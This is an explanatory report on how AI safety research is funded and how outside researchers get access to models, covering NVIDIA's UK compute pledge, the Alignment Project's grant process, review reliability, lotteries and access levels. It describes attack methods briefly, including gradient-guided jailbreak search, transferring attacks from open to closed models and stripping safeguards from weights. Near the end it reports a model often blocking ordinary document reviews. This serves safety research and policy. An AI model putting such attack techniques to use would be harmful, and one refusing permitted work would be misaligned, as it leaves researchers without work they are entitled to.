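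The researchers will receive computing capacity instead of money, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said the capacity would be dedicated to the safety of AI agents, The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) reports. Most of it will go to the wider British research community. webindia123's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026) lists the other recipients as Imperial College London and two university-led laboratories, BOLD and SOFAIR.

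Neither laboratory works mainly on safety. The government's announcement, *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*, describes BOLD as a project to rethink how AI learns from the world. Jakob Foerster leads it at Oxford, with University College London (UCL) and Imperial. SOFAIR, led by David Barber at UCL with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh, will develop open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware. Imperial's share is for safety engineering and robotics, but Carrillo (2026), in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, reports that the college has not said which projects or departments will benefit. The laboratories may start new safety projects with the compute, or some of their existing work may already qualify.

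BOLD plans to begin with 12 fellows and 18 doctoral students (University of Oxford, *Oxford to host new UK AI research lab*, 2026). If BOLD got even a tenth of one year's compute, those 30 people would have an average of about $167,000 worth each, roughly 24 times the yearly allowance of a Cooperative AI Foundation fellow.

BOLD and SOFAIR also had support before the pledge. The government had promised them up to £60 million over six years, and NVIDIA's compute comes on top of this, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026). One of NVIDIA's vice presidents says in University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab festival launches* that the company had already given the teams behind BOLD academic grants, compute and engineering help. Some of the research would have happened anyway, so how much the pledge funds that would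 not otherwise have happened probably depends more on the larger share for everyone else.

Little is known about how that share will work. At the time of the announcement, NVIDIA had not settled which cloud companies would supply the compute, on what commercial terms or with what technical design. According to Radar Digital, NVIDIA also gave no amounts for individual laboratories. Neither Radar Digital nor EconoTimes names a body that will choose among other applicants. The pledge will be a pass-through scheme if a university consortium or public funder chooses, and more like a very large direct scheme if NVIDIA or its cloud partners do.

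The dollar figure is also a poor measure of the quantity of compute. $50 million a year would buy 25 million GPU-hours at $2 each, about half of what Isambard-AI can supply, but only 5 million at $10 each, about a tenth. Even 5 million is seven times what the Center for AI Safety's 80 GPUs could provide. A donor can make the same gift look several times larger by valuing it at list price instead of at cost.

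NVIDIA has commercial reasons to be generous. Its cloud partners build their data centres around its chips, so any money it pays them may help finance more orders. NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* describes CoreWeave's construction in Britain and a plan by BT and Nscale for data centres at three BT sites, though it doesn't connect any of these companies with the pledge. NVIDIA also plans to invest in five British startups, in fields from biomolecular modelling to quantum error correction. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, also saw benefits beyond safety research, saying in a statement quoted by webindia123 that the donation would help the country's "AI innovators" bring their ideas to life.

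### Dependence on the supplier

Credits can steer research towards the donor's products. A team with $1,000 in OpenAI credits and none elsewhere will naturally test OpenAI's models first. Donors also influence the choice of questions. Many of the experiments Thinking Machines proposes would help a company that releases open-weight models do so more safely. NVIDIA's programme includes developing reproducible evaluations, partly with its own OpenShell and Sentry technologies. If those evaluations become standard, later researchers may have to use NVIDIA's tools to compare their results with earlier ones.

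An obvious reply is that safety researchers need these specific models. To find out whether a widely used commercial model will help with a cyberattack, researchers have to test that model, whoever pays. Zou, Kolter and colleagues, for instance, needed access to GPT-4 to learn that their automated attack worked on it.

The reply works well for research on particular products but is weaker for general claims, such as that language models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. A study of one company's models can't establish that, because the behaviour might come from that company's training methods. Repeating the 500-million-token experiment on models from three companies takes 1.5 billion tokens, and credits from one company pay for only a third of them. Asking whether the team would have bought the same access with cash is one way to judge how much an award has steered a project.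 An intermediary can reduce the problem by pooling credits from several suppliers or by giving cash instead.

OpenAI invites research on how people might misuse its API, but participants must follow the same usage policies as everyone else. Requests that test a model's willingness to help an attacker can look just like an attacker's requests. Researchers who think OpenAI has suspended them by mistake can appeal through its help centre, so the company whose model is being tested also decides whether the test may continue. Because the model is closed, the same is true for researchers who pay in cash or receive credits from an independent charity.

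Open-weight models make it easier to switch providers. A researcher who loses access to Tinker can download the original model, rent GPUs elsewhere and repeat the training, which requires some money and a few weeks of engineering. If OpenAI or Anthropic retires a closed model, nobody outside the company can rerun experiments that used it.

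## How applicants are chosen

An intermediary with more applicants than GPUs or credits can use three filters to choose among them. Eligibility rules determine who may apply, merit review identifies good proposals, and trust checks establish who can safely hold the resource, whether that is public money or a powerful unreleased model. A capable researcher can fail any one of these filters even if they pass the other two.

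The Alignment Project is a fund that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) set up for alignment research. According to its *Clarification Questions* (2025), a lead applicant needs an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant. Doctoral students typically don't have one, so even a student with several good papers and a new way to detect deception in language models would need a university employee to lead the application.

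Merit review could exclude a mathematics professor who wants to move into alignment. The Alignment Project welcomes people from other fields but warns that approval is less likely without evidence of successful work in the field. A very good idea from a newcomer could therefore lose to an ordinary one from an established group.

A trust check could exclude a four-person nonprofit that wants to study an unreleased model, even if its papers are strong. Resolution, an alignment nonprofit founded in 2026, expects AI companies to withhold such models from independent groups that haven't invested heavily in security, and a team of four can hardly afford that investment.

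Funders often use one filter as a stand-in for another. For example, an employment contract gives the funder an organisation that can sign an agreement, account for the money and answer for misconduct, though it is no evidence of ability. The Alignment Project can get the same accountability by pairing an independent researcher with an organisation that manages the grant. Its own trust checks are mostly financial. Staff verify an applicant's legal registration and finances, and reject applications that show instability or a risk of fraud. These checks reveal little about whether a group could protect a model from theft, so that requires separate security vetting.

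### The Alignment Project

The fund opened in July 2025 with over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists public bodies in Britain and Canada, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic among the fund's first backers. The fund offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, up to £5 million in AWS credits across all projects, and venture capital for companies. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026 and brought the total to £27 million.

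Applicants began with an expression of interest, which The Alignment Project's *Application Guidance* limits to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and 200 on the budget. They also listed five relevant research outputs. Proposals had to pass all of five criteria:

- relevance to the fund's research priorities
- feasibility within the time and budget
- innovation beyond incremental improvements
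- actionability, meaning tangible results that others can use
- a team and resources likely to deliver the work

AISI researchers, called Research Sponsors, assessed the expressions of interest. Each shortlisted applicant then worked with a sponsor for three or four weeks to improve the methods, plan and budget. A panel reviewed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decisions. The sponsors did not sit on the panel, because AISI did not want them to advocate for projects they had helped to write.

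AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of at most 7.5% overall and 59% for shortlisted applicants. About 94% of the rejections happened at the first stage, so the sponsors had far more influence than the independent panel over who was rejected. The timetable allowed one week for this stage, or more than 110 applications a day.

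The two-stage design saves applicants a lot of work. If an expression of interest takes 10 hours and a full application takes 80, the 800 applicants and 101 finalists spent about 16,000 hours in total. Full applications from everyone would have taken 64,000 hours. But most applicants were rejected on the basis of a few pages, and unsuccessful applicants got no individual feedback.

If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000. The subjects ranged from economics to learning theory. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including when a system should deliberately forget information. The winners came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. This may be due as much to where experienced alignment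 researchers work as to any bias in the review. Some researchers won more than once, which the rules allow if the proposals are distinct. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* reports that Benjamin Van Roy is involved in two projects.

AISI and the government both said that a second round would open in summer 2026. By August, however, the Alignment Project had posted a notice on its website that AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The notice gave no reason. Several members of the team that ran the fund, including AISI's chief scientist Geoffrey Irving, had by then announced that they were founding Resolution. Losing them may have made another round harder to staff, but this is speculation. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that he was leaving for family reasons and planned to stay on as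 an adviser.

### How far reviewers agree

Reviewers often disagree about the same proposal. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a sample of 2,076 applications to the US National Institutes of Health in which agreement between individual reviewers was 0.34, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) reports that correlations between grant reviewers in American and European programmes often fall between 0.2 and 0.4.

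Averaging several scores helps because individual errors partly cancel out. If two reviewers' scores correlate at r, the averages of two separate panels of k reviewers should correlate at kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). When r is 0.34, this gives 0.61 for panels of three and 0.67 for panels of four. If two panels of three each fund half of the same proposals, and scores follow a bell curve, a proposal that one panel funds has about a 71% chance of being funded by the other, compared with 50% if the panels chose at random.

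Reviewers can agree much less about the best proposals. In the same NIH sample, agreement fell to zero in the top-ranked groups. Part of the fall may come from using the same reviewers' scores to form those groups, but finalists are also more alike than a full set of applicants. The Alignment Project's panel had to choose 60 projects from 101 that had passed one review and that sponsors had helped to improve, so chance probably played a large part in some of its final decisions.

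*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) summarises an Australian study that measured how much funding decisions depend on which reviewers score an application. The researchers repeatedly redrew the reviewers' scores for 2,705 applications. Of the 620 that had won funding, 59% would sometimes have lost with other reviewers. Panel discussion doesn't reliably reduce this dependence. In another study, two panels scored the same 65 proposals, and their scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores.

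Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. In a study of 6,873 American heart and lung grants, when a grant that later led to a top-10% paper was paired with one that did not, reviewers had ranked the more successful grant higher only about 52% of the time. This figure understates how well review works, because the study could not include rejected applications, many of which may have been poor. But a systematic review of 105 studies found that grant review predicts later performance weakly at best, and that its clearest effect is a bias against innovative work.

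These findings come mostly from medicine and other established sciences. Alignment reviewers might agree even less, since some want mathematical guarantees and others want experiments on current models. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* attributes much disagreement among reviewers to such differences in emphasis rather than incompetence. A panel with mixed priorities may therefore score proposals less consistently but be less likely to miss a whole line of research.

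### Ways to allocate

Expert panels are the usual method, but there are several others.

| Method | What it rewards | What it costs applicants | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Broad support and a good track record | Days or weeks of writing | Luck near the cut-off, caution about unusual ideas |
| First come, first served | Speed and early news of the scheme | Little writing | Good late applicants find nothing left |
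| Nomination by an existing funder | Earlier success with that funder | Almost nothing extra | One funder's mistakes spread to others |
| Staged awards | Quick, visible results | Repeated reports or applications | Slow research loses support too early |
| Partial lottery | Reaching a quality threshold | About as much as a panel | Tiny score differences decide who enters the draw |

First come, first served makes more sense for compute than for cash, because an unused GPU-hour is lost, while unspent money can go to a better proposal later. Most funders that accept applications continuously still judge their quality. The Astralis Foundation urges people to apply early to *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, its $10 million call for work on how smaller powers can make AI safer, but it still assesses each proposal. The first form should take under an hour. The Alignment Project compared all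 applications after a fixed deadline, so early applicants had no advantage.

Some hosts use nomination, which means that another organization chooses their users. The Center for AI Safety, for example, relies on Schmidt Sciences to choose its new users. Nomination saves the host a review but removes an applicant's second chance. If two funders each overlook half of all capable applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated, a quarter of those applicants get nothing, compared with half if the second funder only follows the first.

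Staged awards let a funder judge work instead of promises. Resolution planned to raise $100–150 million at first, and at least ten times more if it could show that it was successfully exploring many lines of research in parallel. It has since received $160 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving, as Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports. The grant gives one organisation more than four times the Alignment Project's total funding.

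How a staged scheme measures progress matters greatly. Britain's Gateway route ties extra GPU-hours to how much of its award a project has used, which may reward heavy use as much as good results. Frequent checks can also discourage risky research. Wang notes that the clearest evidence that a funding rule produced more exceptional work comes from a scheme that tolerated failure for a long time. The Alignment Project is stricter and normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on milestones. A small nonprofit without savings might struggle to pay its staff while it waits.

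Some funders use partial lotteries because reviewers can't separate similar proposals. The British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation, for example, set a minimum standard and draw winners at random from the proposals that meet it. The British Academy began trialling a lottery for small research grants in 2022 and extended the trial to 2028 after both applicants and winners became more diverse (*Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases*, 2025). Because the applicant pool also became more diverse, the lottery may work partly by persuading more people to apply.

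In a simple draw, a clearly weaker proposal can win while a stronger one loses, as *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out. Some funders avoid this by funding the best proposals automatically and holding the lottery only for the middle group. But *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) found that these designs are very sensitive to single scores. In real review data, including some from the Swiss National Science Foundation, changing one review by one point could move an applicant's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points.

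Goldberg and colleagues propose making each applicant's chance of an award rise steadily with their score. For example, if four applicants score 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 and there are two awards, the funder doubles each score, subtracts 0.6, and sets results below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. The chances are then 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%, which add up to two awards. If the second applicant's score rises to 0.45, the funder subtracts 0.65 instead to keep that total. The second applicant's chance becomes 25% and the third's 75%, so a small change in score has only a small effect.

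Lotteries would also help funders measure additionality, the research that happens only because of a grant. Winners and losers of a random draw are similar on average, so a funder could compare what each group went on to produce. A panel picks winners because they look stronger, which makes this comparison much harder. Trust checks should come before the draw, so that only applicants who pass them can win access to a dangerous model.

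Some funders are experimenting with giving individual reviewers more power. With a "golden ticket", one reviewer can fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Wang tested the idea on 10,625 papers that a leading machine learning conference had rejected, measuring success by later citations. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as papers picked at random. When Wang selected as many rejected papers as would equal 10% of the year's accepted papers, those with the highest average scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than those with one strong supporter. Citations are a poor measure of safety value, but on this evidence a fund with money left over should probably support the rejected proposals with the highest average scores.

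Applicants can also review one another's proposals. The ALMA observatory in Chile has them rank proposals for telescope time, which, like time on a shared cluster, is scarce and lost if unused. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) found that two reviewers put the same pair of proposals in the same order more often than expected by chance. Peer ranking gives a busy host many reviewers while using few of its own resources, but it takes up researchers' time and requires them to judge their competitors.

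### Safety research that also advances capabilities

A funder has to define safety research before anyone can judge a safety proposal. In *Our priority research areas*, the Alignment Project accepts work on either of two problems: preventing AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even if they attempt them, and designing systems that don't attempt them. This definition allows useful ideas from many fields, but it also covers dual-use work that makes models more capable.

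Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is a familiar example. Resolution calls it today's primary alignment technique. It also helped turn language models that only continued text into commercially successful chatbots.

One of the Alignment Project's grants raises the same problem. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. Current optimisers produce good models, but researchers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The new one follows a known probability distribution, so it might let developers steer training away from misaligned solutions. The project will also test whether a change to model architecture can speed up training and improve performance.

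Faster training would help anyone who builds powerful models, whether or not they care about safety. None of the fund's five published criteria covers this possibility, though individual backers may apply their own. A supporter of the grant could answer that companies already work hard on better optimisers, so one academic project adds little to capabilities, while far fewer people study how to make training predictable. Speed may also be necessary for the safety benefit, because developers are unlikely to adopt a safer optimiser that slows training. A critic could reply that companies might adopt the faster architecture and ignore the steering.

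A ban on all dual-use work would be too strict, since much of what researchers learn about how models work could also help to improve them. Funders could instead compare how much a project would help safety with how much it would improve models. Thinking Machines Lab proposes a similar comparison for cybersecurity. It suspects that skills such as detecting attacks and hardening systems mostly help defenders, while exploiting flaws and evading detection mostly help attackers. Reviewers of alignment proposals would have to guess both effects before the research begins. Resolution will also review its work for dual-use risks before publication, when it knows the results. That review can stop a dangerous method from spreading, but only after the money has been spent.

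Funders can also ask whether the research would happen without them. AISI's smaller Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, looks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to AISI's *Grants*. The Alignment Project asked applicants to explain in their short budget statement why they needed help. However, its five criteria did not include whether the research would happen without that help, so an applicant with several other grants could score as well as one with no other funding.

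### When companies fund the pool

AI companies that pay for safety research have an interest in what it finds. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's $7.5 million (£5.6 million) contribution does not influence the Alignment Project's selection process and only allows more projects to receive funding. OpenAI joined after applicants had submitted their proposals, which supports this claim. At the average grant size, the contribution would pay for about 12 projects.

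The fund's rules allow each backer to review and score applications by its own criteria. A company might use that right to support work that suits its products, or to avoid paying for an embarrassing study. Other backers could still fund the study, which is an advantage of pooling money from governments, charities and competing companies. The arrangement also leaves AISI in charge, whereas a body governed by AI companies now manages the AI Safety Fund.

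Advisers can have conflicts too. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that one of the fund's advisers, Zico Kolter, is on OpenAI's board. Another, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that received a grant to develop an AI system with less capacity to pursue its own goals. The Alignment Project says its advisers guide its direction and research focus, and its published process doesn't give them a vote on individual grants. But an adviser who helps set priorities can favour a project without voting on it. Such conflicts are hard to avoid in a small field, because the people best qualified to advise often run organisations that need money.

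AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, but its guidance gives no detailed procedure for doing so. A stronger policy would require AISI to publish each reviewer's interests, bar reviewers from discussing applications from their own organisations, and record which backer paid for which project. Outsiders could then check whether company money went to different kinds of research than public money.

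Backers may also affect what happens after selection. The Alignment Project decides publication restrictions case by case, depending on who funds the work, and expects that investors may want to protect commercial information. Researchers own what they invent, but the fund gets a free licence that it can pass on to others, possibly including its company backers. This could help good safety methods reach the strongest models, and it gives companies a reason to contribute. Researchers who plan to criticise a backer should settle their right to publish before they sign, since the terms are typically not negotiable.

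## Levels of model access and the research each allows

A researcher who wins a grant may still lack the model access their experiment needs. Some experiments require more than a commercial API offers, such as the values computed inside the model, fine-tuning or a copy of the weights, and a company can allow some of these without the others. Researchers commonly distinguish between black-box access to only a model's outputs, grey-box access to some of its internals as well, and white-box access to all of them. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) lists 19 separate forms of access, and later taxonomies build on this list.

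### From outputs to weights

The lowest level of access is sampling, in which a researcher sends prompts and collects the answers. This is enough to measure how often a model does something, such as touching files it should leave alone. But the result depends on which version the company provides. Public versions are usually trained to refuse some requests, and they also have classifiers, which are separate programs that block such requests. If such a model doesn't explain how to attack a power grid, the researcher can't easily tell whether it is unable to or is refusing. A company can help by switching off the classifiers or providing a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse. It can also reveal the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. All of this still counts as black-box access.

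Log-probabilities help with harmful answers that are too rare to turn up in tests. Before a model produces each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. At standard settings, the probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_i is its logit, and the log-probability is the logarithm of p_i. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole answer. Suppose that the five tokens of a harmful answer have probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.5, 0.04 and 0.01. The answer then has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing. A researcher who can only sample needs about three million attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once, while one with log-probabilities can calculate the figure from a single run. The calculation covers only that exact wording, however, and a model may be able to express the same harmful content in thousands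 of ways.

Access to activations, the intermediate values a model computes for a given input, might let researchers distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. Outputs and log-probabilities can't do this reliably, since the text may be identical in both cases. A researcher can record activations while the model processes statements known to be true or false, then train a simple classifier called a probe to tell the two apart. If the probe also works on new statements, the model's internal state probably contains information about truth. However, the model may not use that information, and the probe may have learned something else, such as a difference in wording.

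Researchers can check this by changing the activations, as in the experiment that turned "truth" into "lie". They can also set some activations to zero or copy them from one run into another. Bucknall and Trager treat reading and changing activations as separate permissions, because a researcher can learn something by switching off part of a model without seeing the original values.

With access to gradients, researchers can test a model against an attacker who searches efficiently for weaknesses. Gradients show how a small change to the weights or the input would affect a chosen quantity, such as the probability of a harmful answer. If an attack adds 20 tokens to a prompt and the vocabulary has 100,000, there are about two million ways to replace one of those tokens, and trying them all takes two million runs. With gradients, one forward and one backward pass through the model roughly ranks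 all two million, and the researcher can test the most promising few hundred.

Researchers can sometimes work without a closed model's gradients by finding an attack on an open-weight model and then trying it on the closed one, as Zou, Kolter and colleagues did with GPT-4. But if the attack fails on the closed model, that is weak evidence that no better attack exists.

Fine-tuning helps to show whether safety training has removed a dangerous ability or only hidden it. If a model's score on a hacking test rises sharply after training on a few dozen examples, the model probably had most of the ability already. If the same rise takes thousands of examples, the training may have taught the model to hack. Basic fine-tuning services train the model on examples the researcher supplies. Deeper access lets researchers choose the loss function, the formula for what training rewards and penalises, or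 use reinforcement learning.

A researcher with the weights can try to remove a model's safeguards by any method, including ones that a company's service does not support. This is the best test of what someone who stole the weights could do. In principle, a company could allow most other white-box experiments without handing over the weights, but it could then monitor the experiments and retire the model. Even the weights don't show where a behaviour came from. Finding that out can require control of the training data, as in the two safety studies on Isambard-AI.

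These steps don't follow a strict order. Customers have been able to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud without seeing its activations. Kembery and colleagues warn that describing access as a spectrum can suggest that its uses grow steadily with each step, when those uses may depend on the model and the task. The steps can also overlap, since users with access to one part of a model may be able to work out another part that is hidden.

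### What researchers needed in 2023

Bucknall and Trager studied how limited access affected safety research and which permissions mattered most. In April 2023 they collected 66 papers, starting with work that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture had published since 2020 and adding papers that cited it. They recorded the models and type of access used in each paper, and interviewed 12 researchers.

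In 26 of 37 papers, company researchers studied only models to which they had internal access, while academic researchers did so in one of 18. Six papers in the whole sample relied on an API alone. Five of those were about evaluation, which mostly involves observing a model's behaviour, and none were among the 44 alignment and interpretability papers. Almost three quarters of the alignment papers used fine-tuning, while the interpretability papers were the most likely to read or change a model's internals.

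Seven mainly academic interviewees said access often determined whether they could pursue a project. One could not study how models respond to fine-tuning because the largest open models were too expensive and complicated to fine-tune. Several also mentioned abilities that appeared only in the largest models. In one example, a user tells a model to let x and y stand for certain words and then continues the conversation. GPT-4 could follow this easily, but an open model with 20 billion parameters struggled, so there was little point in studying how the open model did it.

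Eight interviewees complained about missing information. Bucknall and Trager give the example of an author who attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had not been trained that way. A brief statement from the company about the model's training would have prevented the mistake, whereas more samples from the model would not have.

The paper counts probably understate the demand for deeper access, because they reflect what researchers did with the access they had. The sample also leans towards companies, and only seven of its papers concern robustness. Some of the findings are also dated. Interviewees thought interpretability methods were too immature for the largest models, so lack of access was not yet holding that field back. The National Deep Inference Fabric now supports interpretability experiments on large open-weight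 models. Those models have also improved greatly, so outsiders can use them to study many abilities that only closed models had in 2023, though not the newest abilities.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build research APIs that provide logits, fine-tuning and more information about each model. The APIs would also offer "model families", sets of related models that differ in size or training, and keep old versions available so that others could repeat experiments. Companies would give the most sensitive access only to the most trusted researchers, and would give no project more access than it needed.

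An independent organisation could run such a system as an intermediary between developers and researchers. Bucknall and Trager also warned that the organisation might break competition law, make AI research harder to enter or concentrate more power in the leading companies.

### Model access, information and time

Bucknall and Trager treated information about a model as one kind of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) makes it a separate dimension and adds time as a third. It focuses on outsiders who test models for dangerous abilities, a narrower group than safety researchers in general.

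A company can also give evaluators information about the model's training data, the tools and settings of the deployed system, its own test results, and its safeguards. It may only confirm that its internal results don't contradict an evaluator's, as OpenAI did for METR, or it may hand over full reports and transcripts. With the full records, an evaluator can see, for example, whether a reassuring score came from a version with its safeguards switched on.

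Outside evaluators often have very little time with a model. They had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a week or less before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they don't have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

More of one dimension of access can sometimes make up for less of another. For example, access to log-probabilities lets evaluators get precise results from fewer runs. But a backdoor is very hard to find from outputs alone, even with the full training dataset, and extra information helps little if an evaluator has no time to read it.

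Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Outputs, chain of thought, training checkpoints, helpful-only versions, classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, sampling settings, classifier responses | Activations, gradients, custom loss functions, full access to classifiers |
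| Information | System prompt, outline of training topics, how safeguards work and perform | Evaluation methods, tool configurations | Detailed training data, full internal reports, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or when release depends on the results |
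| Proposed match in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

They believe companies could offer AL2 now with little security risk. OpenAI, for instance, had already allowed some outsiders to fine-tune its models or see log-probabilities. AL3 was more speculative because no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model by January 2026.

Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as leaving too little time for custom tests, yet give it the same 20-day minimum as AL2. They also class reading activations as grey-box access but leave it out of AL2, the grey-box level, so an interpretability researcher would need AL3. They worked from public information, so some companies may have privately given more access than the levels imply.

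### The EU Code's wording

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. The part that covers outside testing, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced models and was written on the assumption that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires "adequate access" for evaluation teams, and Appendix 3.5 extends this to independent outside evaluators, though Charnock and colleagues describe the Code as calling for "appropriate" access. Adequate access includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues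 match these three standards with AL1, AL2 and AL3, but this is their interpretation, since the Code does not sort kinds of access by standard.

That interpretation may be too lenient. It treats activations and gradients as beyond the state of the art, but the Code lists both among its examples of adequate access, and its glossary defines items introduced by "including" as a minimum. A company could still argue that activations are not appropriate for a particular test, especially because the Code calls for it to consider the security risks of deeper access.

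AL1 also looks weak as a general minimum. According to the Code's first recital, appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The Code also requires companies to use state-of-the-art techniques, such as fine-tuning, to draw out a model's abilities. Fine-tuning begins at AL2 in Charnock and colleagues' own scheme.

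The Code is less strict about time than Charnock and colleagues sometimes suggest. It requires enough time to design, run and analyse the tests, and gives 20 business days as an example of what suits most risks and methods. A company could defend a shorter period for a simple test, but would struggle to justify a week for a complex new one.

Companies do not need outside evaluators if a model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be acceptable, or if they search early and find nobody qualified.

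After release, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable public version, to its chain of thought, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

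These terms could help an academic who tests models for dangerous abilities, but the company publishes the criteria for choosing evaluators. The terms are much less useful to a researcher who wants to invent a better training method or understand how models represent truth. The Code mentions support for scientific study of models only as one example of how a company might monitor them after release.

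### Studying a model and using one

A safety researcher may want a model as the subject of an experiment or as an assistant that writes code, checks arguments and runs experiments. An assistant should be as capable as possible, cheap enough to use heavily and unlikely to refuse legitimate work. Access to its activations doesn't matter much. A researcher studying a model may need its activations, the ability to fine-tune it and a version that won't change during the project. Prefilling, where the researcher writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues it, is also useful.

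A project may need one model to study and another as a research assistant. For example, an interpretability researcher could study an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model and use a leading commercial model to write the analysis code. The researcher has excellent access to the first model but depends on a company for the second. Credits for publicly available models can meet the need for an assistant well, at least while companies sell access to their best models.

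Outsiders can also have one kind of access to a model without the other. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 essay, one person recalled that OpenAI had readily given outsiders the base version of GPT-4, the model before its training as an assistant. The commenter said most had little interest in it because it was much less useful than the finished product. But the base version could be essential for studying how that training changes a model.

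### The case for model access parity

The essay argues that safety groups outside the leading AI companies should be able to use the same models as company employees. It calls this "model access parity" and suggests that it might be worth more than giving outside groups ten times as many staff. It lists five possible causes of a gap in access, starting with the one that seemed most serious.

1. Non-release: a company keeps its best model internal or gives it only to selected partners.
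2. Delay: employees get a model months before anyone else.
3. Safeguards: the public version refuses work that the internal version will do.
4. Cost: outsiders can't afford as much use as employees get, or rate limits prevent it.
5. Missing fine-tuning: employees can adapt the model to their tasks and outsiders cannot.

The author expected public models to be three to six months behind the best internal ones. The effect of this delay depends on how fast AI progresses. Suppose AI assistance multiplies research speed by U(t) at time t. With a delay of d, employees' advantage over outsiders is U(t) / U(t − d). If U doubles every six months, a three-month delay always gives employees an advantage of a factor of about 1.4. If U doubles every month, the same delay gives them a factor of 8.

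The essay illustrates this with forecasts from the AI Futures model, which projects how quickly AI could automate AI research. The first three columns of figures below come from the essay, and the last is calculated by dividing them. None of the figures are measurements, and both delayed figures for June 2028 have question marks in the essay.

| Forecast date and most advanced AI | Speed-up with the newest model | With a model 3 months old | With a model 6 months old | Employees' advantage |
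|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028, automated coder | 2.8× | 2× | 1.5× | 1.4–1.9× |
| February 2029, AI better than top experts | 84× | 9× | 3.3× | 9–25× |
| May 2029, superintelligence | 1,700× | 84× | 9× | 20–189× |

The speed-ups are for software research and development. The author expects the table to overstate the gap for outside groups, which often work on problems where AI helps less. Alignment theory and policy, for instance, have fewer quick, automatic ways to check an answer. The forecast also depends on progress accelerating as sharply as the model predicts. If growth stays exponential, a fixed delay leaves outsiders behind by the same factor every year.

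Commenters disputed several parts of the argument. One doubted that companies would stop releasing better models, since they need the revenue. The author replied that a company could keep growing as more people adopted existing models, or could find other income, but gave only about a 10% chance that the Mythos generation of Anthropic's models would be the last on general sale. That estimate weakens the case for treating permanent non-release as the main threat, though delays could still be serious.

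The author had expected safeguards to matter little and had not heard safety researchers complain about them, but several commenters then did. One reported that cybersecurity safeguards had recently been a huge problem for research on AI control, which seeks to prevent harm from models that may be misaligned. Another, who worked on strategy at the research organisation Forethought, found that Anthropic's Fable model fairly often blocked ordinary document reviews. A third had used Fable for about two million tokens of interpretability work without trouble. These anecdotes don't show how common the problem was, but they suggest that a researcher's topic and wording could make a big difference.

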